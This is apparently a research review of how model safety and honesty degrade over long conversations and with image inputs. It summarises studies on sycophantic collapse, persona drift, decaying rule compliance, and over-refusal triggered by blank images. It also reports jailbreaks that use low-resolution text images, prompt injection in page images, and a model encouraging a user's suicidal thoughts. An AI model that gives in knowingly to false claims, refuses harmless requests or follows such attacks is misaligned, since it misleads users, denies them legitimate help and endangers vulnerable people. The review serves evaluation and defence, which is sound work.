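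As in TAF-MED, rankings on opening messages only partly predicted rankings in longer conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth on opening messages but 11th and 14th in the longer conversations, mainly because they used more flattery and more artificially human speech. Claude Opus 5.5 fell only from fourth to fifth. General ability did not reliably predict rule-following either, since GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 outperform Grok 4.7 on a broad capability index but broke more of the rules.

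Five turns are still few compared with the months-long exchanges behind some reported harms. Huang and colleagues cite an analysis of chat logs from users who reported psychological harm, in which chatbots claimed to be sentient much more often in longer conversations. We can't tell from such logs whether long conversations lead chatbots to make these claims, the claims keep people talking, or both.

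### Developers' own tests

Anthropic publishes separate results for single messages and whole conversations. For the conversations, its policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model writes that user's messages. The scores below come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, and Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September:

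| Model | Topic | Safe replies to single messages | Appropriate throughout a conversation | The same, with the claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Suicide and self-harm | 98.8% | 63% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Suicide and self-harm | 99.3% | 60% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Child safety | 99.95% | 88% | 96% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Child safety | 99.9% | 84% | 100% |

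Dividing the conversation score by the single-message score would not validly measure retention, because the two scores have different pass criteria. The model passes on a single message if its reply doesn't assist the harm, but it passes a conversation only if it behaves appropriately throughout. In the conversations, the simulated user also tries to steer the model toward a harmful outcome.

The larger number of replies must explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. If each of Fable 5.1's replies independently had a 99.3 percent chance of being safe, a conversation would need about 73 replies before the chance that all of them were safe fell to 60 percent. Neither card's description of the method gives the number of turns, so an outsider can't calculate the actual rate per reply. If the conversations had ten replies each, for example, a 60 percent pass rate would correspond to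 95 percent per reply. That would be about seven times the failure rate on single messages, though by a stricter standard.

The effect of the system prompt suggests that the models already have most of the ability they need. Fable 5.1's score on self-harm conversations rose from 60 to 94 percent when it was given the instructions Anthropic uses in its claude.ai app, with no change to its weights. Developers who build on the model don't get those instructions automatically, and Anthropic encourages them to add similar ones.

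Newer Claude models are not clearly better at these conversations. Without a system prompt, the models listed in the two cards scored between 54 and 74 percent on suicide and self-harm, with error margins of 9 to 14 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the older models listed, scored highest. Fable 5.1 is no longer the latest model, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor in November.

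Anthropic's reviewers also read the conversations and found that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. But it usually kept refusing the most dangerous steps. In one test about influence operations, it helped with ordinary campaign messages but would not write the posting schedule that would have made fake accounts look independent. A pass-or-fail score can't distinguish a partial lapse like this from a complete one.

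The reviewers looked at whether an early sign of distress still affected Claude Sonnet 5's later replies. In these conversations, the user mentions something like losing a job, then later asks a question that could elicit information about a suicide method, without mentioning the distress again. Sonnet 5 recognized the risk about as often as Sonnet 4.6 did, but it acted on that recognition less consistently and more often gave details relevant to a method.

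## Do honesty and rule-keeping last as long as competence?

Besides refusing harmful requests, a model should stay honest when a user disagrees, avoid endorsing an answer when every option is wrong, and keep following rules it was given early in a conversation. Some studies of these behaviors also measure the model's knowledge or abilities in the same conversations, which studies of refusals over many turns rarely do.

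### Holding on to an answer

*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) turns multiple-choice medical questions into conversations. In the accuracy test, the model first chooses between the right answer and a wrong one. Each later message offers another wrong answer and asks the model to stick with its choice or switch. The model succeeds only if it keeps the right answer through every message. The abstention test works the same way, except that "none of the above" replaces the right answer and every suggestion is wrong.

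The team tested 17 models on three sets of questions. These are the results for five of the larger models on MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam:

| Model | Accuracy with all options shown at once | Kept the right answer | Kept "none of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 89.8% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 56.3% | 32.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72.4% | 70.8% | 33.8% |
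| Qwen 3 32B | 70.2% | 5.9% | 6.1% |
| Average of all 17 | 57.4% | 41.0% | 25.0% |

Guo and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 16.4 points on average and correct abstention by 32.4. They calculated both drops from the same starting figure, 57.4 percent, which is the models' accuracy when they saw all the options at once. The drop in abstention should start from how often the models chose "none of the above" when they saw all the wrong options at once, so the reported drops don't show that abstention is twice as fragile as accuracy.

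The tables omit that rate, and the text is inconsistent about it. Several models, including Llama 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, are first described as near or below random chance, but the text later gives these two a starting rate of 60 to 70 percent. That range matches their accuracy on another set of questions.

The comparison depends on the models' initial rate of correct abstention, which is missing. Accuracy retention is 41.0/57.4, or 0.71. If that initial rate was 57.4 percent, abstention retention is 0.44, clearly lower than accuracy retention. If it was 35 percent, abstention retention is also 0.71.

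Qwen 3 8B, 14B and 32B also distort the averages. All three finished at about 6 percent on both tests. If each question has five options, a model that flipped a coin at every step would finish at 6.25 percent, so these models were probably guessing. Without them, average accuracy falls by only 7.5 points, from 56.1 to 48.6 percent, while abstention finishes at 29.0 percent.

In the final scores, the stronger models were still much worse at defending "none of the above" than at defending a right answer. On difficult cases from medical journals, GPT-5.2 kept the right answer 76.2 percent of the time and "none of the above" 49.0 percent.

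The conversation may not have caused most of this difference. In a separate two-turn test on MedQA, GPT-5.2 gave up a correct "none of the above" for a wrong suggestion only 4.2 percent of the time. At that rate, it would keep about 88 percent of its correct "none of the above" answers through three successive wrong suggestions. To finish at its score of 69.5 percent, it would have had to choose "none of the above" about 79 percent of the time at the start. On this estimate, about two thirds of its failures came at the opening question, before the user had suggested any alternative.

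The two-turn test also measured how often models switched when the new suggestion was right. On MedQA, they accepted an average of 65.7 percent of right suggestions and 36.3 percent of wrong ones. Most could therefore partly tell right suggestions from wrong ones, but they switched too readily. On the journal cases, GPT-4o accepted 94.4 percent of right suggestions but also 53.0 percent of wrong ones.

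The models had to answer without reasoning first. Choosing "none of the above" also means asserting that every option is wrong, which is slightly different from admitting uncertainty and may take more medical knowledge than recognizing one right answer. The models could therefore have abstained poorly partly because they lacked competence.

### Giving way to the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun et al., 2025) tested 17 models in five-turn conversations and counted how many turns each model held its position. In one scenario, the model defended an assigned side of a debate while the user repeated the same sentence of disagreement. In the others, the user asked a question that assumed a stereotype or a false claim, then defended that assumption with personal experience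 and other arguments.

The average number of turns held, out of five, was:

| Model | Debate | Stereotype | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.44 | 0.85 | 1.45 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 1.23 | 2.92 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.47 | 2.73 | 2.92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.85 | 2.72 | 3.21 |
| o3-mini | 4.97 | 2.31 | 2.98 |

Larger models and those trained to reason generally lasted longer. But an average near 1 means many conversations went wrong at the first or second reply. GPT-4o often failed to challenge the stereotype in the opening question, so its low score only partly reflects a loss of resistance over time.

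To test whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge, Hong and colleagues took cases where a model had initially failed to point out a false assumption and asked it directly whether the assumption was true. The models correctly answered "false" in 51 to 75 percent of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, the model had the relevant knowledge but had not used it to correct the user.

*FIGS* (2026), which presents a newer sycophancy test, points out that users in this benchmark never offer a valid reason to change position. A model that ignored all evidence would get a perfect score. In the debate scenario, changing sides isn't necessarily dishonest either, since the researchers assigned the model's position and chose debatable topics.

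Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, extended the test to 25 turns and newer models. Another language model plays a mistaken user who reads each reply and chooses a new argument in response. A model collapses when it states the false fact or the stereotype as a general truth in its own voice. Partial concessions don't count. Out of 100 questions of each kind, the cumulative share of collapses was:

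| Model | False fact, by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The rates for false facts include the 2 to 8 percent of questions on which a model didn't give the correct fact even in its first reply. Claude Sonnet 5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, which may have biased its own result.

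A five-turn test misses many failures, but more turns also give a model more chances to collapse. Among conversations that had not yet collapsed, GPT-5.6 Terra's collapse rate on false facts was about 6 percent per turn up to turn 10, then 2 to 4 percent. Claude Sonnet 5's rate also fell, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's was steady at first and lower later. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose, from about 15 percent per turn in turns 2 to 5 to 32 percent in turns 6 to 10. As in TAF-MED, the rate may fall only because the remaining cases are easier, but for three of these four models, the extra collapses on false facts could occur without any weakening of resistance.

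Much of the effect came from the simulated user's skill. By turn 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro had collapsed on 20 percent of false facts when the user sent the fixed messages from the 2025 benchmark, and on 50 percent when the user adapted. Positions weakened after 44 percent of emotional appeals, about twice the rate for appeals to logic.

The best evidence that honesty can fail while knowledge remains comes from the models' written reasoning. Tang and colleagues had a judge model check whether the correct position still appeared in that reasoning when a model collapsed. On false facts, it did in 83 percent of the collapses they analyzed for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in 50 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. In one case, about how traffic lights detect cars, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that agreeing with the user would be a lie, then agreed anyway. A fact can appear in the reasoning of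 a model that has come to doubt it, so these percentages may overstate how often a model knowingly gave in. But many of these failures can't be a simple loss of knowledge.

All four models resisted stereotypes better than false facts. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because safety training penalizes endorsing stereotypes, while no comparable training teaches a model to defend a fact against a persistent user. That is plausible, but a model's confidence may also be lower for an obscure fact than for the principle that a stereotype is wrong. The collapse rates for stereotypes also leave out some harmful replies, such as those that deny any prejudice but advise treating everyone in a country as a potential thief.

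### The assistant's persona

Developers train a model to behave like a character, a helpful and harmless assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character inside three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the model's normal assistant behavior.

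They call the resulting direction the assistant axis. A model's position on it indicates how closely its internal activity resembles normal assistant behavior. When the researchers pushed activations toward the assistant end, the models gave fewer harmful answers to prompts that asked them to play a harmful character, so the axis affects behavior as well as reflecting it.

The team then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Models stayed near the assistant end when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved away from it when the user discussed emotional problems as if in therapy or pressed the model about its own nature. In one conversation, Llama gradually presented itself as a distressed user's companion and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

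The model seems to respond mostly to the user's latest message rather than to the number of turns, and users' messages change as a conversation becomes more personal. The content of the latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10 percent of the change since its previous reply. If the model were drifting steadily, its position should depend heavily on where it had been before. Ordinary requests can also bring a model back. After a role-play prompt, Qwen consistently gave unethical information, but after several how-to questions, it refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the samples.

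A model's distance from the assistant end only moderately predicts harm. When a first message assigned a role and a second asked a harmful question, the model's position correlated with its rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant end, but the model gives more harmful answers when it plays the demon.

Lu and colleagues limited the drift with a method called activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis. If h is the model's activations at some layer, v is the direction of the axis (scaled to length 1) and τ is the minimum, the method replaces h with

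h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

The product h·v is the model's current position. If τ is 5, the method leaves a position of 7 unchanged and raises a position of 3 to 5 by adding 2 units of v. Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers to role-play attacks by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, gives the reduction as roughly 50 percent in its summary. When the team replayed the conversation with the distressed user, the capped model identified the signs of a crisis.

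The capping result suggests that a developer can strengthen this safety behavior without reducing competence. But the main test used role-play attacks, and the evidence for long conversations is only a handful of replayed examples. None of the three models was among the most capable, and the team tested them without extended reasoning.

Long coding sessions can also change how a model presents itself. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, paused copies of real sessions with coding agents and asked unrelated questions, such as the model's favorite programming language. A model might say it has no preferences in a fresh chat but answer "Python" after a coding session. Of 23 models tested on one long session, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower for assistant-like style, on a scale from 0 to 3, than they did after meaningless text of the same length.

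The change was already present at the first measurement and did not grow steadily over the rest of the 9,643-step session. This again suggests that the content of the context matters more than its length. But naming a favorite language is not a safety failure, and the experiment doesn't show that these models would also be more willing to do harm.

### Prohibitions and requirements

Rules that a user or company sets for a particular conversation appear only in the prompt, whereas a model's refusals come from training. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested such rules over 50 turns. Compliance declined steadily, even with only one rule, given in the first message.

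*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) argues that models follow prohibitions less as a conversation gets longer but keep following requirements. Gamage ran 4,416 trials with 12 models in a simulated debugging session. At turn 2, the model read a file containing eight rules. Three required it to include something in every reply, and five prohibited something. After some routine turns, the user asked for a detailed incident report at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, and a program checked whether the report followed each rule. Most settings had 30 trials.

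Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73 percent of its reports at turn 5 and 33 percent at turn 16, or 22 and 10 reports out of 30. It included the required incident number every time. Results for individual rules exist for only four models. Gemma 4 31B followed all eight rules every time in the basic version of the test. These are the other three models' compliance rates at turns 5 and 25 in that version:

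| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Begin with a status label | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| End with an audit label | 100% → 100% | 43% → 87% | 47% → 33% |
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 77% → 63% | 60% → 10% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% |
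| No headers | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |

The table supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. Most of the decline came from models breaking the ban on bullet points and, in Mistral's case, also the ban on code blocks. They mostly kept to the other prohibitions. Compliance with some requirements was unreliable from the start. Nemotron's compliance with all three requirements rose with more turns, and Qwen usually left out the audit label.

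Strength of habit may explain the pattern better than the difference between prohibitions and requirements. Models often use bullet points in technical reports, so a ban on them has to overcome a strong tendency every time, while avoiding the word "however" is easy. Gamage tried to match the rules for difficulty and rated the bullet-point ban and the incident-number requirement as equally hard, but including a fixed number is arguably much easier than changing the format of a whole report.

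The model may also be copying its own earlier replies. Each reply that includes the incident number gives it another example to copy, while obeying a prohibition leaves no visible example. Once the model has used bullet points, it can copy those too. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this copying from a loss of attention to the rules, and suggests rewriting the earlier replies so that they all comply.

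In a statistical analysis of 4,004 trials, failures were more common in longer contexts, and the number of turns did not help predict them once the analysis accounted for length. But length alone doesn't explain the failures. In another version of the test, Gamage added about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, which made several models break more rules. Neutral descriptions of similar length had little or no effect on the two models that received them. The content of the tool descriptions accounted for 62 percent of the extra failures in Gemini 2.5 Flash and all of them in Llama 3.3 70B. Neither model was among the four with results for individual rules, so the cause of Mistral's decline remains unknown.

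Gamage considers the formatting rules structurally identical to security rules such as "never reveal internal hostnames", because both are prohibitions given in the prompt, but acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether compliance with security rules declines at the same rate. A model may be unlikely to print a password unprompted, in which case the rule could hold as well as the ban on "however" did. If a user asks for the password, the model's tendency to be helpful works against the rule, which might then fail more often.

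Companies therefore have reason to test their own prohibitions late in a session, and to check each one directly, because a model that still adds the right audit label may be breaking another rule in the same reply. But the experiment provides little evidence about trained refusals, because Gamage deliberately chose rules that safety training doesn't cover. It also compares one kind of instruction-following with another, so it doesn't establish that safety declines faster than competence.

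### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that models drift to a stable level and stay there. They measured how differently a test model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, would continue the same conversation. If D is this difference at one turn, their model of the next turn is, in simplified form,

next D = D + a + bD + noise − effect of any reminder

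When b is negative, a large difference D tends to shrink. Without reminders, drift should settle at D = −a/b, where the average change is zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers estimated a at 29.2 and b at −1.43, which gives a level of about 20.4.

In one set of experiments, models either rewrote a passage under fixed rules while the user made conflicting requests, or played customers dealing with a shop or an airline. The models' difference from GPT-4.1 fluctuated but did not keep growing. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 of the customer conversations lowered the average difference by 6 to 12 percent. A judge model's rating of how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and character rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

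The equation adds less support than it seems to. If D simply varied at random around a constant level, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and the same calculation would give a b of about −1. Most of the estimates are close to that. They are consistent with D not growing steadily, but they don't show that anything pulls the model back. With reminders, the estimate for Llama 8B was −2.44. Under the equation, any distance from the stable level would then grow by 44 percent each turn and switch direction, so the level would not be stable. These estimates also come from conversations of only eight turns. For Llama 70B, the estimated level was slightly higher with reminders than without.

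Behavior can also stabilize at a bad level. Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell quickly up to turn 13 and then more slowly, so it may also have been leveling off, but at 20 percent or less. Similarly, a model with constant chances of giving in and recovering can settle at a low share of safe replies. Dongre and colleagues leave safety-critical conversations to future work, and difference from GPT-4.1 does not measure honesty or harm.

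Reminders seem to help, though it isn't clear why. *ContextEcho* found that one short exchange restating the assistant's identity and demonstrating the expected style restored that style in nearly all the models measured. But based on control exchanges, much of the benefit seemed to come from interrupting the session rather than from the reminder's content. Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions before compliance usually drops below half, which means about every 10 turns for Mistral and every 7 for Qwen, but the study didn't test this.

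Asking a model to write its own reminder can make it follow fewer rules. *StateWise* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B in conversations where users changed the rules along the way. The model followed 89 percent of the current rules at the first turn and 65 percent at the eighth. When the researchers asked it to list the current rules before each answer, it followed fewer of them, and only 0.3 percent of its lists were fully correct.

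*Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, DriftBench, in which models accurately restated rules while breaking them. These models had not forgotten the rules, so a reminder would help only if it made them give the rules more weight.

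## Does image resolution change what a model refuses?

Many language models accept images, which vary widely in size. As with long prompts, outsiders usually can't tell how much of that range a model's safety training covered. In the few experiments on this axis, larger blank images made one open model refuse more harmless requests, and low-resolution images of text made several models refuse fewer harmful ones.

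Before a language model processes an image, a network called a vision encoder divides the image into small squares and turns them into tokens, which join the text in the context window. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, uses one token for each square of 32 × 32 pixels, so doubling the length of each side of an image quadruples the number of tokens. An image of 256 × 256 pixels takes up 8 × 8 = 64 tokens, and one of 1,536 × 1,536 pixels takes up 48 × 48 = 2,304.

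Many systems instead convert every image into the same number of tokens, and *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that the main commercial services bill images at a fixed token count. On such a service, a larger image may give the model no more input than a small one.

### A blank image

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, sent models the same requests with and without a plain white image, and used no attack. The image was always the same, so it carried no information about what the user was asking.

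The team used 100 ordinary instructions, 100 harmless requests that sound sensitive, and 100 harmful requests. These are the results for four hosted models, which are available only through a company's service, without and then with the image:

| Model | Refused ordinary instructions | Refused sensitive-sounding requests | Gave harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% |
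| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% |

Three of the four models refused 23 to 51 percentage points more of the sensitive-sounding requests. Those requests covered only deception and harassment, so the team repeated the test on these three models with 300 requests on ten topics, including privacy, self-harm and violence. The increases were slightly larger, at 35 to 52 points.

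The image also made these models give somewhat fewer harmful answers. But they already gave few without it, so the change mostly affected people with legitimate questions.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 22 percentage points more often with a black image than with a white one of the same size. This counts against an explanation Zhang and colleagues consider, that models are reasonably more cautious with images because people attach them more often to risky requests. If that were the reason, any two uninformative images should have the same effect. Telling the three affected models to ignore the image removed only about a quarter of its effect on refusals.

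The image itself barely affected Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a system message telling it to disregard any attached file raised its refusals of sensitive-sounding requests from 14 to 40 percent, even though no file was attached. Some of that increase came from having a system message at all, because a system message that only told it to respond to the text raised refusals to 24 percent.

### Image size or prompt length?

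GPT-4o mini refused 44 to 46 percent of the sensitive-sounding requests whether the blank image measured 256, 512 or 1,536 pixels a side. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused most often with the smallest image. These services may process images in ways that hide their original size, so the results don't show how the models would respond to more image tokens.

On Qwen3-VL-8B, which the team ran on its own computers, refusals of harmless requests rose with size. But a larger image also makes the prompt longer, and the added length could have been the cause. To test this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the image with a neutral sentence, repeated until it took up about as many tokens. Without any addition, the model refused 54 percent of the sensitive-sounding requests. With additions, it refused:

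| Tokens added | As repeated text | As a blank image |
|---|---|---|
| About 64 | 47% | 73% |
| About 260 | 50% | 76% |
| About 2,310 | 54% | 86% |

The text never raised the refusal rate above 54 percent, so prompt length can't explain the increase. At the largest size, the model refused 33 requests with the image that it accepted with the text, and the reverse happened once.

The presence of an attachment can't explain the difference between 73 and 86 percent either, because every image condition had exactly one attachment. It seems to account for more than half of the total effect, since the smallest image added 19 of the 32 points. Something about the larger visual input added the rest. The experiment can't show whether that was the number of pixels or image tokens, because on this model the two rise together.

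In the text control, 2,300 tokens of filler didn't make this model more cautious, but the control didn't test much longer filler, such as 100,000 tokens.

The size trend also appeared with grey and black images. In each color, the largest image added 12 to 19 points more than the smallest. But the evidence that size matters comes from a single model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which the team chose because it had reacted most strongly to a blank image among five open models.

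This failure differs from those on the text axes. In a separate run on Qwen3-VL-8B, adding a blank image lowered the share of ordinary instructions answered from 98 to 95 percent, and the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer from 2 to 1 percent. Neither competence nor safety, measured by attack success, fell much, but the model lost much of its ability to tell a sensitive subject from a harmful request. With the largest image, it answered 14 percent of the harmless but sensitive-sounding requests, compared with 46 percent without an image, a retention of 0.30.

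### Models that react differently

Three other open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral 12B, showed no significant change on harmless requests, so the effect doesn't seem to come from alignment training in general. It doesn't seem to follow a steady trend across model generations either, since a blank image raised refusals by 8 points in the oldest of three Qwen versions, 1 point in the next and 28 in the newest. A new release can change the vision encoder, the pretraining data and the safety training at once, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

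Adding a blank image to harmful requests raised the share of harmful answers from 48 to 81 percent for Pixtral 12B and from 37 to 76 percent for LLaVA 1.5 7B, an older open model. In an example about phishing, the model warned that the request was illegal before answering the text-only version, but with the image attached it gave a detailed guide without first warning the user.

Broader tests of harmful requests found much smaller effects. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on requests that already used jailbreak techniques. On average, adding a blank image raised the attack success rate only from 34.8 to 37.0 percent, and adding random noise or a nature photograph raised it by less than one percentage point. An image of an authorization document raised it to 47.7 percent, so an image's content mattered far more than its presence.

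Large changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average over 16 models. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ten open models separately. Adding a blank image lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests in six models, raised it in three and left it unchanged in one. Seven of the ten changed by less than four percentage points. The largest change was in Qwen3-VL-2B, which refused 86 percent of the requests without the image and 96 percent with it.

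These near-null results are consistent with the large effect on harmless requests. Most of the ten models already refused more than 90 percent of harmful requests without an image, which left little room for an increase. A harmless request on a sensitive subject is closer to the boundary between answering and refusing, so a small change in the input changes the outcome more often. Neither *MMJailBench* nor Li and colleagues varied the size of the blank image.

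### Text that is hard to read

Developers can fit more text into a context window by turning it into images, because an image of a page can take up fewer tokens than its text. *Render Before Reading* cites an estimate that this can reduce the number of tokens as much as tenfold with almost no loss of legibility. Lowering the resolution saves more tokens, which matters for long documents.

*Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how image resolution affects refusals. The researchers put 770 harmful requests into a role-play framing, turned them into images at nine resolutions, and asked models to answer the text in each image. Three judge models rated the responses, and people decided the 4 percent of cases on which the judges disagreed.

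At the lowest resolutions, the models couldn't read the text, so they almost never gave harmful answers. At intermediate resolutions they could read most of it, and harmful answers became much more common. At high resolution, harmful answers fell to roughly the same level as for ordinary text.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no harmful answers when the requests came as text. When they came as images, it gave harmful answers 42.9 percent of the time at the resolution where it failed most often, although it could still transcribe 92 percent of the characters correctly. Qwen3-VL 235B, a much larger relative of the 8B model, gave harmful answers 35.1 percent of the time with clear images and 67.4 percent at its worst resolution, where it transcribed 96.5 percent of the characters.

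If transcription counts as the capability, both models show asymmetric extrapolation, with safety falling more than capability between clear and degraded images. Claude's safe responses fell from 100 to 57.1 percent, a retention of 0.57. Its transcription retention was at least 0.92, because accuracy on clear images can't exceed 100 percent. Qwen's safety retention was 0.50, and its transcription retention was at least 0.965.

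However, transcription is a narrow measure of competence. *Visual Text Compression as Measure Transport* (2026) points to evidence that models that accurately read text in images may still reason about it unreliably. The harmful answers show that the models understood a good deal, but the judges also counted a response as harmful if it merely agreed to help. A fairer test would degrade harmless questions in the same way and score the answers.

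These figures also describe each model at its most vulnerable resolution, so they show how large the gap can become rather than its size for a typical low-quality image.

### Does the number of tokens explain it?

Song and colleagues tested whether the models had too little input, since a low-resolution image produces fewer tokens. They added empty space around the degraded text until the image produced about as many tokens as a clear one. This increased the token count eightfold for Qwen3-VL 235B, but its rate of harmful answers hardly changed, going from 67.4 to 69.4 percent. The rate for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 fell from 47.1 to 42.1 percent, still well above its 4.7 percent with clear images of the same size.

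The total number of tokens therefore isn't the cause. But the padding added tokens only for empty space, so refusals may still depend on how many tokens represent the text itself.

The empty space also didn't make Qwen3-VL 235B more cautious, although larger blank images had that effect on the 8B model. These results don't directly conflict, because the models and requests differ, but they suggest that extra blank pixels don't reliably protect against harmful requests.

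### Late recognition and "cognitive overload"

A model processes its input through a series of layers, and Song and colleagues looked for the layer at which harmfulness becomes detectable. For each layer, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the layer's activations, on 120 harmful and 120 harmless texts, and then applied the probes to images. Clear images of harmful text registered as harmful in the early layers, while degraded ones at first resembled harmless text and registered as harmful only in deeper layers.

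The team's explanation is "cognitive overload", in which the model uses so much of its early processing to decipher the text that it fails to check whether the request is safe. Earlier research suggests that refusals depend heavily on the early layers, so a model that recognizes harm only in later layers may not refuse.

The probes show that the model recognizes harm later, but the experiment doesn't show that this delay causes the harmful answers, so that explanation remains a hypothesis. One would expect a delay whenever text takes longer to read. A more direct test would be to move the recognition of harm to an earlier layer and check whether refusals return.

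Other findings fit the idea that refusal depends on reading. Li and colleagues found an average of 88 neurons per model that respond to harmful text, and disabling them lowered refusals in all ten models. They found few or no comparable neurons for harmful pictures. If a model relies on the same neurons to refuse harmful text in images, it may refuse less reliably until it has turned the image into something close to text.

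But the effect depends on how the image is degraded. Blur raised Doubao's rate of harmful answers from 3.5 to 46.9 percent, whereas noise, distortion, stray lines and missing patches raised it only to between 9.5 and 13.8 percent. Overload could explain the difference if blurred text is much harder to decipher, but testing this would require comparing the kinds of damage at equal legibility.

Another possible cause is that safety training included few blurred images of harmful requests. Song and colleagues argue that degraded images are familiar to the model, because the activations they produce overlap with those from clear images on a two-dimensional map. But such a map discards most of the information in the activations, and even if the model saw similar images in pretraining, safety training may not have covered them.

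As a remedy that needs no training, the team also told the models to transcribe the image, judge whether the text was harmful, and only then respond. Qwen's rate of harmful answers dropped from 67.4 to about 4 percent. On 300 harmless document tasks, the three models tested never wrongly refused and gave better answers than before. The main drawback was that responses became about twice as long.

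This shows that the models could still recognize the requests as harmful. It is weaker evidence for overload, because the instructions had the models read the text first and also explicitly told them to check for harm. Either change, or both, may have caused the improvement.

### How far the result reaches

Much of the effect depends on the role-play framing. Song and colleagues repeated the test with plain requests on two models, and the rates of harmful answers were far lower:

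| Request and image | Doubao-Seed-1.6 | Qwen3-VL 235B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, clear | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| Plain, degraded | 9.2% | 11.7% |
| Role-play, clear | 5.2% | 35.1% |
| Role-play, degraded | 47.1% | 67.4% |

With plain requests, safety retention was 0.94 for Doubao and 0.91 for Qwen. Doubao transcribed only 78 percent of characters correctly at its worst resolution, so its safety probably fell less than its reading. Qwen's safety still fell slightly more than its reading. But harmful answers to plain requests rose by a factor of 2.6 for Doubao and 3.8 for Qwen, so the weakness exists even without role play.

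Putting harmful requests into images doesn't always weaken refusals. In *MMJailBench*, models gave harmful answers to 50.7 percent of requests written as text and 40.6 percent of the same requests shown in images. Most of the difference remained when Wang and colleagues excluded the cases a model had misread. In *MMAligner* (2026), by contrast, four open models' refusals of unsafe requests fell by about 32 percent on average when the input included images. The effect evidently depends on the models and on how the researchers built the requests.

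Only one group has reported weakened refusals while the text in an image was still legible, and it found this below normal image quality. Its clearest images were about as sharp as an ordinary scan, and at that sharpness refusals had recovered. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect that very large or very sharp images would weaken refusals. The largest blank image that Zhang and colleagues tested was 1,536 pixels a side, which is smaller than many phone photographs.

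Another safety behavior, resistance to prompt injection, failed more often at higher resolution. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a document to get a model to follow them. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) found that the model followed planted instructions more than 25 percentage points more often when the page image was widened from 704 to 1,280 pixels. The model also scored lower on ordinary questions about the documents at the coarsest setting, with 42.2 compared with 48.7 at the default. Here low resolution protected the model partly by making the documents harder for it to read, as it did in the unreadable images of Song's experiment.

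### More images and longer videos

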